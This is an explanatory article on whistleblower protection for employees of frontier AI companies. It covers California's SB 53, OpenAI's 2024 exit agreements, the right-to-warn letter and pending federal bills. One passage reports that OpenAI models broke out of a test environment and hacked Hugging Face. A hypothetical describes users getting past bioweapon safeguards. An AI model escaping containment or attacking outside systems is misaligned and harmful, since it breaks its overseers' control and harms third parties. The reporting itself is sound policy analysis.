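# Whistleblower protection laws for AI company employees

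## What whistleblower protection adds to published safety reports

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts more than fifty federal statutes with such protections. Protections aimed at companies that build artificial intelligence are newer. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, includes some, and a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has been before Congress since May 2025.

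Suppose an AI company is about to release a new model, and its draft safety report states that safeguards keep the model from giving useful help with biological weapons. An engineer on the testing team has results in which a persistent user got around those safeguards about one time in five. A manager calls the results noise, and the company publishes the report unchanged. The manager may be right, but nobody outside the company can judge, because nobody outside knows the results exist, and the engineer would risk their job by disclosing them.

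### What SB 53 makes companies disclose

SB 53 applies to any frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, have heavier duties. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires two public documents and two that go privately to the state.

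A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does if they have, when it brings in outside assessors, how it guards unreleased models against theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

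Developers must then publish a transparency report for each new model, on or before the day of release. Smaller developers' reports can be fairly thin, covering basics such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage), the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The companies decide most of the content. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the legislature set no particular standard for these disclosures and only asked developers to explain whether and how they manage the risk. Developers may also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security,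 provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Incident reports are the first of the private documents. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, as defined by the statute, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model.

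Large developers also send the Office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish those assessments. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries late in the process in response to opposition. The public cannot obtain the summaries or the incident reports through a public records request. Starting in January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated report on the incidents each year.

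The company writes all four documents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, describes the reasoning. Frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check what they are told. To do that, those bodies need something to compare the company's account with, which SB 53's reporting duties do not themselves provide.

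### How a hazard stays out of the reports

A hazard can be missing from all four documents because the company does not see it, judges it to be below the reporting threshold, or conceals it.

A company can be unaware of a result its own engineer has seen, because the people who draft its transparency report work from summaries, and a result that one manager has dismissed may never reach them. This is the most charitable reading of the hypothetical case. An employee's report can correct this kind of failure, but only if someone inside the company noticed the problem. Whistleblower law does not help when nobody ran the test.

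When a model is on sale to the public, outsiders can fill some of the gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists the signals that reach regulators whether or not the company discloses anything, among them user complaints, researchers' analyses and competitors' scrutiny. A model used only inside the company produces none of these signals, and regulators may not know it exists. Employees are then nearly the only source of information apart from the company's own filings.

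A hazard can also be well known inside a company that has no duty to report it. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California considered the event below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That threshold may well change. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In November, state officials went further and recommended wider incident reporting and mandatory independent oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such changes would leave less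 for employees to disclose, but someone at the company would still decide, at least at first, whether an event must be reported.

Concealment is harder to deal with. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A large developer that breaks the ban faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state Attorney General can sue for it, and must first find out that the statement was false. The company may not give investigators the information they ask for. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that a November 2026 lawsuit by the state alleges OpenAI refused to give details of the "full universe of incidents" known to it, and that OpenAI disputes this, saying it has been transparent and has engaged constructively with the state.

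Protected reporting by employees is meant to provide a second route for information when published safety reports fail. It is useful only to the extent that it doesn't fail for the same reasons as those reports, and it is only partly independent of them. An engineer who takes results to the Attorney General bypasses the manager, the lawyers and everyone who edited the published report, while one who uses the company's internal complaints channel bypasses fewer of these people. In both cases, the engineer can report only what the company has let them see.

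Whistleblower protection may still be a useful backstop. Whistleblowing works particularly well where companies hold information that outsiders lack, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and frontier AI is such a case. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) adds that a whistleblower programme could be a "force multiplier" for other AI rules, since tips about noncompliance make every rule easier to enforce. Both arguments draw on experience in other fields, such as the tip programmes of US financial regulators, and AI may differ in important ways. A financial regulator who receives a tip about fraud usually has a law to apply and staff who can recognise fraud, but a regulator who receives a tip about a possibly dangerous model may lack an applicable law or staff who can assess the danger.

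### Why protection has to come from a law or a court

Under employment at will, the rule in the United States since the late nineteenth century, an employer can dismiss an employee for "good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all" if the employee has no written contract and no fixed term (Muhl 2001, *The employment-at-will doctrine*). Courts used to defend the rule as even-handed because workers could also quit at whim. Union contracts and the federal discrimination laws that began in the 1960s limited the rule, but neither protects an engineer without a union who loses a job over a safety concern.

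Courts have made some exceptions of their own. The one that matters for whistleblowers, the public-policy exception, began in California in 1959 with the case of Peter Petermann, a business agent for the Teamsters Union. The union had told him to lie to a state legislative committee investigating corruption. He told the truth, and the union fired him the next day. The appeals court held that an employer could not dismiss an employee in a way that defeated the state's policy against perjury.

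Other states followed slowly and disagreed about what "public policy" meant. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court interpreted it broadly. Ray Palmateer had told the police about possible crimes by a coworker, and although no Illinois law required or expressly permitted this, the court allowed his claim because public policy favoured the exposure of crime. In 1983 Wisconsin's highest court required a policy already evident in existing law, and said it was not enough that an employee's conduct was praiseworthy or benefited the public. New York's highest court declined to make any exception and left the matter to the legislature. By October 2000, in Muhl's count, 43 states recognised the exception in some form and seven, including New York, rejected it. The National Conference of State Legislatures cautions that even where an exception exists, the presumption in favour of the employer is strong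 and employees can struggle to prove that they qualify.

The dispute between the Illinois and Wisconsin courts matters for AI because a model can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law. If the company in the hypothetical case knew that its statement about safeguards was false, it violated SB 53, and the engineer can cite that violation. But if the company was honestly and reasonably mistaken, there may be no violation, however dangerous the model, and a court that follows Wisconsin's approach would have little basis for protecting the engineer.

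California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, has a similar limit. It covers employees in every industry, but only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, as the research group LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. SB 53 widens this protection in two ways. Its reporting duties are law, so an employee who reports that the company has broken its own published framework is now reporting a legal violation. It also protects covered employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule.

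Without such a statute, AI employees would have weak protection even by American standards. Whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to implement, states that private companies build most of the models it covers.

### Whistleblowing, leaking, resigning and incident reports

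The engineer blows the whistle by taking the test results to someone able to act on them. If the law forbids the company to punish the engineer for doing so, the report is a protected disclosure, and any punishment for it, including dismissal, demotion or threats, is retaliation. Under SB 53, the engineer can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a person inside the company with authority over the engineer or, in some cases, over the problem.

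An engineer who gives the same results to a journalist is leaking them. The public might learn more, and sooner, and some journalists are very careful with dangerous material, but the engineer does not control what a newspaper prints. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even when danger is imminent. The engineer may also have signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids sharing the company's confidential information.

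Resigning in protest tells outsiders very little by itself. An engineer who leaves and says only that the company has its priorities wrong alerts them to a possible problem, which has some value, but they still don't have the test results. Exit terms can restrict even this general criticism, which was the issue in the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's agreements with departing staff.

A company has a duty to the state to file critical safety incident reports, and an employee who drafts one is doing an ordinary part of the job. In practice, this work can overlap with whistleblowing. Suppose an engineer writes a memo to a superior arguing that last month's loss of control was a reportable incident. The memo may be a protected disclosure, and if the superior agrees, it may also become the first draft of the company's filing. If the superior disagrees and the 15-day filing deadline passes, the engineer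 can tell the state about the missing report, and so in effect about the incident.

### Two tests for the backstop

One test of a whistleblower protection law is whether it brings out information missing from the company's safety reports. A tip adds to those reports if it tells the state or the company's leadership something they did not know, early enough for them to use it. The number of tips doesn't measure this, because many may repeat what the company has already filed.

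The other test is whether the route keeps sensitive details contained. An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, such as details that would help someone build a weapon. The engineer's results carry this risk because the natural way to prove that the safeguards fail is to hand over the questions that defeated them and the answers that came back, which a person planning an attack would want. California's legislature exempted employees' reports, incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

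SB 53 lets companies withhold material to protect trade secrets as well as public safety, but these are different concerns. If a rival learns how a company trains its models, the company loses money and the public may be no worse off. Publishing the questions that defeat a safeguard could endanger the public, even though those questions might have no commercial value.

A whistleblower channel has to reveal the hazard without leaking dangerous information. Doing both is harder than doing either alone, because the details that make an employee's report dangerous are often the ones that make it possible to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which deals with inspection under a future treaty, suggests letting employees disclose only a very small amount of information to the inspector. An engineer might report only that a certain test took place on a certain date and contradicted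 a certain passage of the company's published report. An investigator could then ask the company for the test. But if the company denied that the test had taken place, the investigator would have only the engineer's word and might need the details after all.

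## OpenAI's exit agreements and the demand for a right to warn

An engineer who wants to tell an investigator about a hidden test first has to consider what agreements they have signed. Many people who left OpenAI before May 2024 had promised never to criticise the company in order to keep pay they had already earned. Journalists exposed the arrangement that month, and advocates of AI whistleblower laws still cite it.

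### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, as many Silicon Valley startups do. The company was private and worth about $80 billion, and employees often expected to earn more from their equity than from their salaries, according to Vox. OpenAI granted the equity in "units" that vested over time. Once units vest, the employee has earned them under the pay agreement, and people in the industry tend to think of vested equity as theirs, like salary already in their bank account.

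In its separation letter, OpenAI told departing employees with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep those units. A release of claims is a promise not to sue, which employers often request in exchange for severance pay. In the agreement that Vox published, OpenAI offered no new money for signing, only the right to keep units that had already vested.

The agreement also went well beyond a release. Piper (2024) revealed its terms on May 17 in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, and Willison (2024) reproduced the central passage the same day. Former employees had to keep the company's information confidential and could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

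The ban on mentioning the agreement may have mattered as much as the ban on criticism, because it left outsiders unable to tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had signed away the right to voice them.

In practice, people could have much less than 60 days to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and learned that not signing "could impact your equity". A California employment lawyer told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

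One man turned down the first set of papers and sought legal advice. OpenAI had been telling him that it could cancel his units, but now told him instead that it could stop him from selling them. Shares in a private company have no open market, so employees usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets them sell to investors. OpenAI had held only three since 2021 (CNBC, 2024), and former employees typically could sell only months after current staff. In the new papers, OpenAI stated that it would exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed.

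Both threats were based on the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. The documents repeated the 60-day condition. They also let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and choose who could take part in tender offers. Former employees told Vox that this made them nervous about any single concession, because the company could give up one threat and keep the others.

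Most of the former employees in Vox's reporting gave in and signed OpenAI's exit agreement, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in the company's governance division, refused. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the vested equity he stood to lose at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press took up the story. By their account, the law offered him little protection, so the outcome depended on publicity and his willingness to risk the equity.

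### Altman's apology and the signed documents

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on May 18 in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people did not sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

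Four days later, Vox published documents that were hard to reconcile with this. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on April 10, 2023, and all three signatures on the final page were his. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition. Kwon had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it only about a month earlier.

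Altman had signed documents containing the clauses more than a year before he said he didn't know about them, and OpenAI gave no direct answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge. His signature doesn't prove that he had read them, since chief executives sign long legal documents on their lawyers' advice. Kwon's position seems harder to defend, because the condition in the separation letter was short and in plain language. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the company's practices. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. This is one person's allegation, and no court is reported to have adopted it.

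Altman's other statement, that OpenAI never took back anyone's vested equity, may well be true. The company has repeated it since, and Vox reported threats but no cancellations. The threats still worked, and equity is worth little if its owner can never sell it, even if the company doesn't cancel it.

On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company promised to remove non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. It also released former employees from existing terms, except where OpenAI had promised not to disparage the employee in return. Bloomberg described those released as a majority of past staff. OpenAI also gave up enforcing its non-solicitation terms, according to a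 CNBC report copied in Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*.

The release did not change confidentiality obligations or settle who could sell equity. Asked about tender offers, a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", but the statement did not address when they could sell or how much. In June, OpenAI announced that current and former staff would have the same sales limit, CNBC reported. Earlier offers had penalised former employees who joined competitors, according to Fortune (2024).

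In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five senators asked OpenAI to remove any other provisions it could use to penalise employees who raised concerns publicly, including its power to exclude them from tender offers. NDTV (2024) reported that OpenAI pledged in reply not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, again with an exception for mutual ones. Equal access to share sales remains a company policy, which OpenAI could reverse as long as its governing documents leave sales to its discretion.

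### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, but all four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

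The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how adequate their safeguards are, but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak duties to share what they know with governments. Current and former employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Yet confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. The signers believed ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

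In June 2024 that was a fair description, since SB 53 was still more than a year away.

The signers did not ask for legislation. They asked companies to commit themselves to four principles, which would operate even where no law did:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
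2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with all of these and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

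OpenAI's exit papers clearly shaped the wording of the principles. "Hindering" is broad enough to cover a blocked sale or a cancelled unit. William Saunders, one of the signers, told Business Insider that the principles also grew out of OpenAI's dismissal of another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024). The company had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking.

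The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, but the signers qualified it. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public, which US whistleblower laws have rarely protected.

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members. Google DeepMind did not immediately respond. The hotline partly met the signers' request for an anonymous process, but it led only to the company's own staff. The signers had also asked for a route to regulators and an independent body.

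Some observers found the warning short on specifics. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in that day's New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also noted that the signers' agreements might have forbidden them to say more. Outsiders could not tell whether the signers wrote in generalities because they had nothing specific to report or because confidentiality terms stopped them. OpenAI's release of May 23 did not resolve this because it covered criticism but not confidential facts.

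There is a reasonable case for keeping some of those terms. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and argues that its technology has implications for US national security. It therefore still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. An employee who publishes a model's weights or the details of a security flaw could do serious harm, even with good intentions. The signers largely agreed, since they accepted limits to protect trade secrets.

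This argument supports non-disclosure agreements much better than non-disparagement agreements. A former employee who tells a reporter that OpenAI rushes its safety testing reveals no model weights or methods of attack. A ban on such criticism mainly protects the company's reputation. A mutual promise not to disparage can make sense when two sides settle a dispute, but OpenAI asked for a one-sided promise from people, many of whom had no dispute with it.

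### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI filed a complaint about the contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices securities markets. On July 1 they sent its chair a seven-page letter asking for an investigation. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), they alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities, and to waive any federal reward for whistleblowing. They also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses had made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

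If the allegations are accurate, the consent requirement was probably the most damaging term, because employees who ask the company for permission to report it identify themselves before they report anything. The waiver of rewards also mattered, because the SEC pays whistleblowers whose tips lead to successful enforcement, partly to compensate them for the risk to their careers.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and make it tell past and current staff that they could report to the SEC confidentially. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. OpenAI also said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Outsiders could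 not check the policy until OpenAI published it in October.

To find out how the agreements had worked in practice, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking how many requests OpenAI had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed each one. An answer of zero would have been ambiguous, because staff who thought they needed permission may have decided not to ask.

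The whistleblowers' lawyer told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. No finding or penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. The SEC may have found no violation, or it may have seen little reason to continue once OpenAI had changed the agreements.

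### Voiding a clause and forbidding it

A law can refuse to enforce a silencing contract against someone who has reported, or it can make it illegal to ask for such a contract at all. This choice determines whether the law helps people who are still deciding whether to report.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal bill, would void the clause. Employees could not sign away their rights under the bill, so a company that sued an engineer for breaching a non-disclosure agreement by making a protected disclosure would lose. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but criticise this part because it protects people only after they have come forward. It helps those who know their rights and will risk a dispute, but does little for those who stay silent because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that a contract stops them, whom the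 researchers consider the larger group.

SEC Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits anyone from taking any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, as summarised in Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). A company can break the rule simply by presenting an employee with a restrictive clause. The SEC does not have to show that the clause stopped anyone, as Gitau and colleagues note. In May 2026, the SEC fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing.

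SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making reports the law protects.

Suppose the engineer with the biosecurity results leaves a company that uses OpenAI's old exit agreement, and wants to tell the California Attorney General. Under the federal bill as drafted, the engineer could sign the agreement, make a protected report, and later defeat any attempt to enforce the agreement. Under SB 53, the company would already have broken the law by offering an agreement that prevented the report, if the engineer was a covered employee. Rule 21F-17 would apply only if the agreement also impeded reports to the SEC, as OpenAI's allegedly did.

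A clause that a court would refuse to enforce can still keep people quiet. If a former employee had $2 million in vested units and a lawyer put the chance that the clause was void at 95 percent, the expected loss from speaking would still be $100,000, before legal fees and the strain of a lawsuit against a very rich company. The benefits of a warning go mostly to other people. An employee with seven days to sign may not find a lawyer in time to get such an estimate.

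The company's incentives are the reverse. If the law merely voids the clause, the company risks almost nothing by including it, because at worst it fails to enforce a term that has already deterred most people. A penalty for including the clause changes this only if it is large enough. Chris Baker, a lawyer who won $27 million for Google employees in a case about confidentiality agreements, told the Post that employers have learned that leaks can cost them far more than litigation.

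OpenAI's history is the best evidence that a threat can work without being carried out. The company maintains that it never cancelled anyone's equity, yet most of the former employees Vox described signed the exit agreements. This history is weaker evidence that the agreements suppressed warnings, because nobody knows how many of these employees had anything to report. Jan Leike and Gretchen Krueger did publicly criticise OpenAI's approach to safety after quitting that May, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

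Gitau and colleagues would add a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17 to the federal bill. The ban would cover any agreement that an employee could reasonably read as restricting protected reports, even if a lawyer would read it more narrowly. Companies could object that this puts ordinary confidentiality clauses at risk, since almost any broad promise of secrecy could be read that way. But they could easily avoid this by stating prominently in the agreement that employees may always report to the authorities.

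The existing bans are also narrower than they first appear. Rule 21F-17 protects communication about securities violations, so a report about a model's dangers would normally be protected only if they were connected to such a violation, for instance because the company had misled investors about them. SB 53's ban protects a covered *employee*, and it is less clear how far it helps former employees, whom the federal bill expressly includes. Neither ban gives the letter's signers all they wanted, because neither requires a company to tolerate public criticism. A company could comply with both while keeping OpenAI's lifelong non-disparagement clause, as long as it added an exception for every report these laws protect.

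Enforcement depends on someone showing the contract to a regulator. OpenAI's former staff had promised not to acknowledge that their contracts existed, and the SEC received the documents only because a few people took the risk of sharing them.

### What the companies promise now

OpenAI has publicly changed the most. It published its internal reporting policy, then three pages long, in October 2024. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, it was the first frontier AI company to do so. The AI safety concerns listed in the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) were violations of laws, regulations or company policies, so the policy left out the lawful dangers that had prompted the open letter.

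The current version of the policy, which OpenAI (2026) adopted in January, invites staff to raise any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm. They may go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and the company promises not to retaliate. The policy lists Congress, the SEC and the California Attorney General's hotline among the options, and mentions reports about potentially catastrophic safety issues. Leaks to the media still count as misconduct, though an appendix on the European Union acknowledges that EU law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public interest.

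AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company and judged that it significantly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. AIWI also explained that an engineer should not rely on the policy alone, because an internal policy generally creates no enforceable right unless it expressly does so, and standard at-will terms may override its apparent promises. If OpenAI breaks those promises, the employee may therefore have to rely on a statute.

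Anthropic has published less about reporting, and its published material covers a narrower range of concerns. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic had no public whistleblower policy in late 2025 but said it planned to share more. The company has since released a policy on suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. AIWI noted that other misconduct and violations of law fall under separate policies that Anthropic had not made public. Some former Anthropic staff had also signed non-disparagement agreements. The company has stated that they may disclose that they signed, and that it will not enforce the agreements against people who want to raise safety concerns.

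Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. In answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private. Outsiders can't compare a private policy with what the law requires, though the policy might be a good one and employees can presumably read it. The Information reported that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish their policies.

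Exit terms are even harder to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic have described parts of theirs after public pressure, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to have published standard exit agreements. Someone considering a job at one of those three may have no way to learn what the company will ask them to sign when they leave.

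## State laws in force and bills before Congress

California has a whistleblower protection law for employees of frontier AI companies, and Illinois will have one from January 1, 2027. Congress has not passed such a law, but a bipartisan whistleblower bill is pending. Some, but not all, of the broader AI proposals that followed in 2026 include whistleblower protection.

| Law or bill | Date | Status | Protects whistleblowers? |
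|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never became law | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No, though an early draft did |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792 / H.R. 3460) | Introduced May 2025 | Pending | Yes |
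| Defence bill amendment SA 6115 | Proposed June 2026 | Outcome unclear | Yes |
| Great American AI Act | Released June 2026 | Discussion draft | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026 | Pending; sponsor announced a revision in November | No, as introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Announced November 2026 | Outline | Announcement does not mention them |

### How the state laws passed

California first tried to protect AI whistleblowers with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of very large models to guard against catastrophic harm and barred them from punishing employees who reported a failure to do so. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. His main objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. This objection had little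 to do with whistleblowers, but a California governor can't veto part of an ordinary bill, so the employee protections were rejected too.

Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025. At first, the bill contained little besides whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. Transparency and incident-reporting duties were added that summer, after experts whom Newsom had convened following the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The whistleblower protections are in the Labor Code, separate from the reporting duties.

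An early draft of New York's RAISE Act barred developers from retaliating against employees, but the final version has no such section. Some law firms' web pages still describe the draft, which could mislead employees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft, finds similar whistleblower protections in California's and Illinois's laws and lists none for New York.

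The RAISE Act's lack of a whistleblower section may hurt engineers in New York less than it seems. Most states' general whistleblower laws protect only reports of legal violations, but Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. The RAISE Act also creates new duties, and employees can report violations of those duties under the state's general law. A whistleblower section would still have helped, if only because engineers could have found the rule in the AI statute itself.

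Illinois's SB 315 resembles California's SB 53, but it requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California normally allows, and requires large developers to hire independent auditors. Both laws require companies to tell covered employees their rights and give them a way to report anonymously inside the company. The Future of Privacy Forum also mentions two other state AI laws from 2026, Virginia's SB 384, which directs a state commission to study licensed organisations that would check AI companies' safety work, and Connecticut's SB 5, which requires employers who give notice of mass layoffs to say whether AI played a part.

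### The federal bills

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. The other original sponsors were Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, according to the official record of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored the House version, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). LawAI had published its own criteria for an AI whistleblower law and found that the bill met almost all of them.

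The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as amendment SA 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress treats as must-pass. By August, Sayidali and colleagues thought this amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote. The amendment also covers contractors, which they consider an improvement.

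It is unclear what happened to SA 6115. Senators propose hundreds of amendments to the defence bill each year, and most never get a vote. The full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the text from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet finished its own. In several recent years, leaders of the two armed services committees have negotiated the final text in private and included provisions that one chamber never voted on, so SA 6115 could still be included. It would need a determined advocate in those talks, and Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, not the Armed Services Committee.

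Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. The 269-page discussion draft covered safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits, workforce policy and other subjects. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it drew on several earlier bipartisan bills, including whistleblower legislation. The draft would have forbidden AI companies to retaliate against employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, though, it left out the notice of rights and the anonymous internal channel that California and Illinois require.

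On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors from both parties introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill keeps the transparency reports, audits and incident reporting, and adds a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but it drops the whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, called those protections the draft's best-thought-out provision and found the omission odd, because the bill also sets up a confidential channel for the public to report incidents. An engineer could use that channel, but the bill would not stop their employer from firing them for it.

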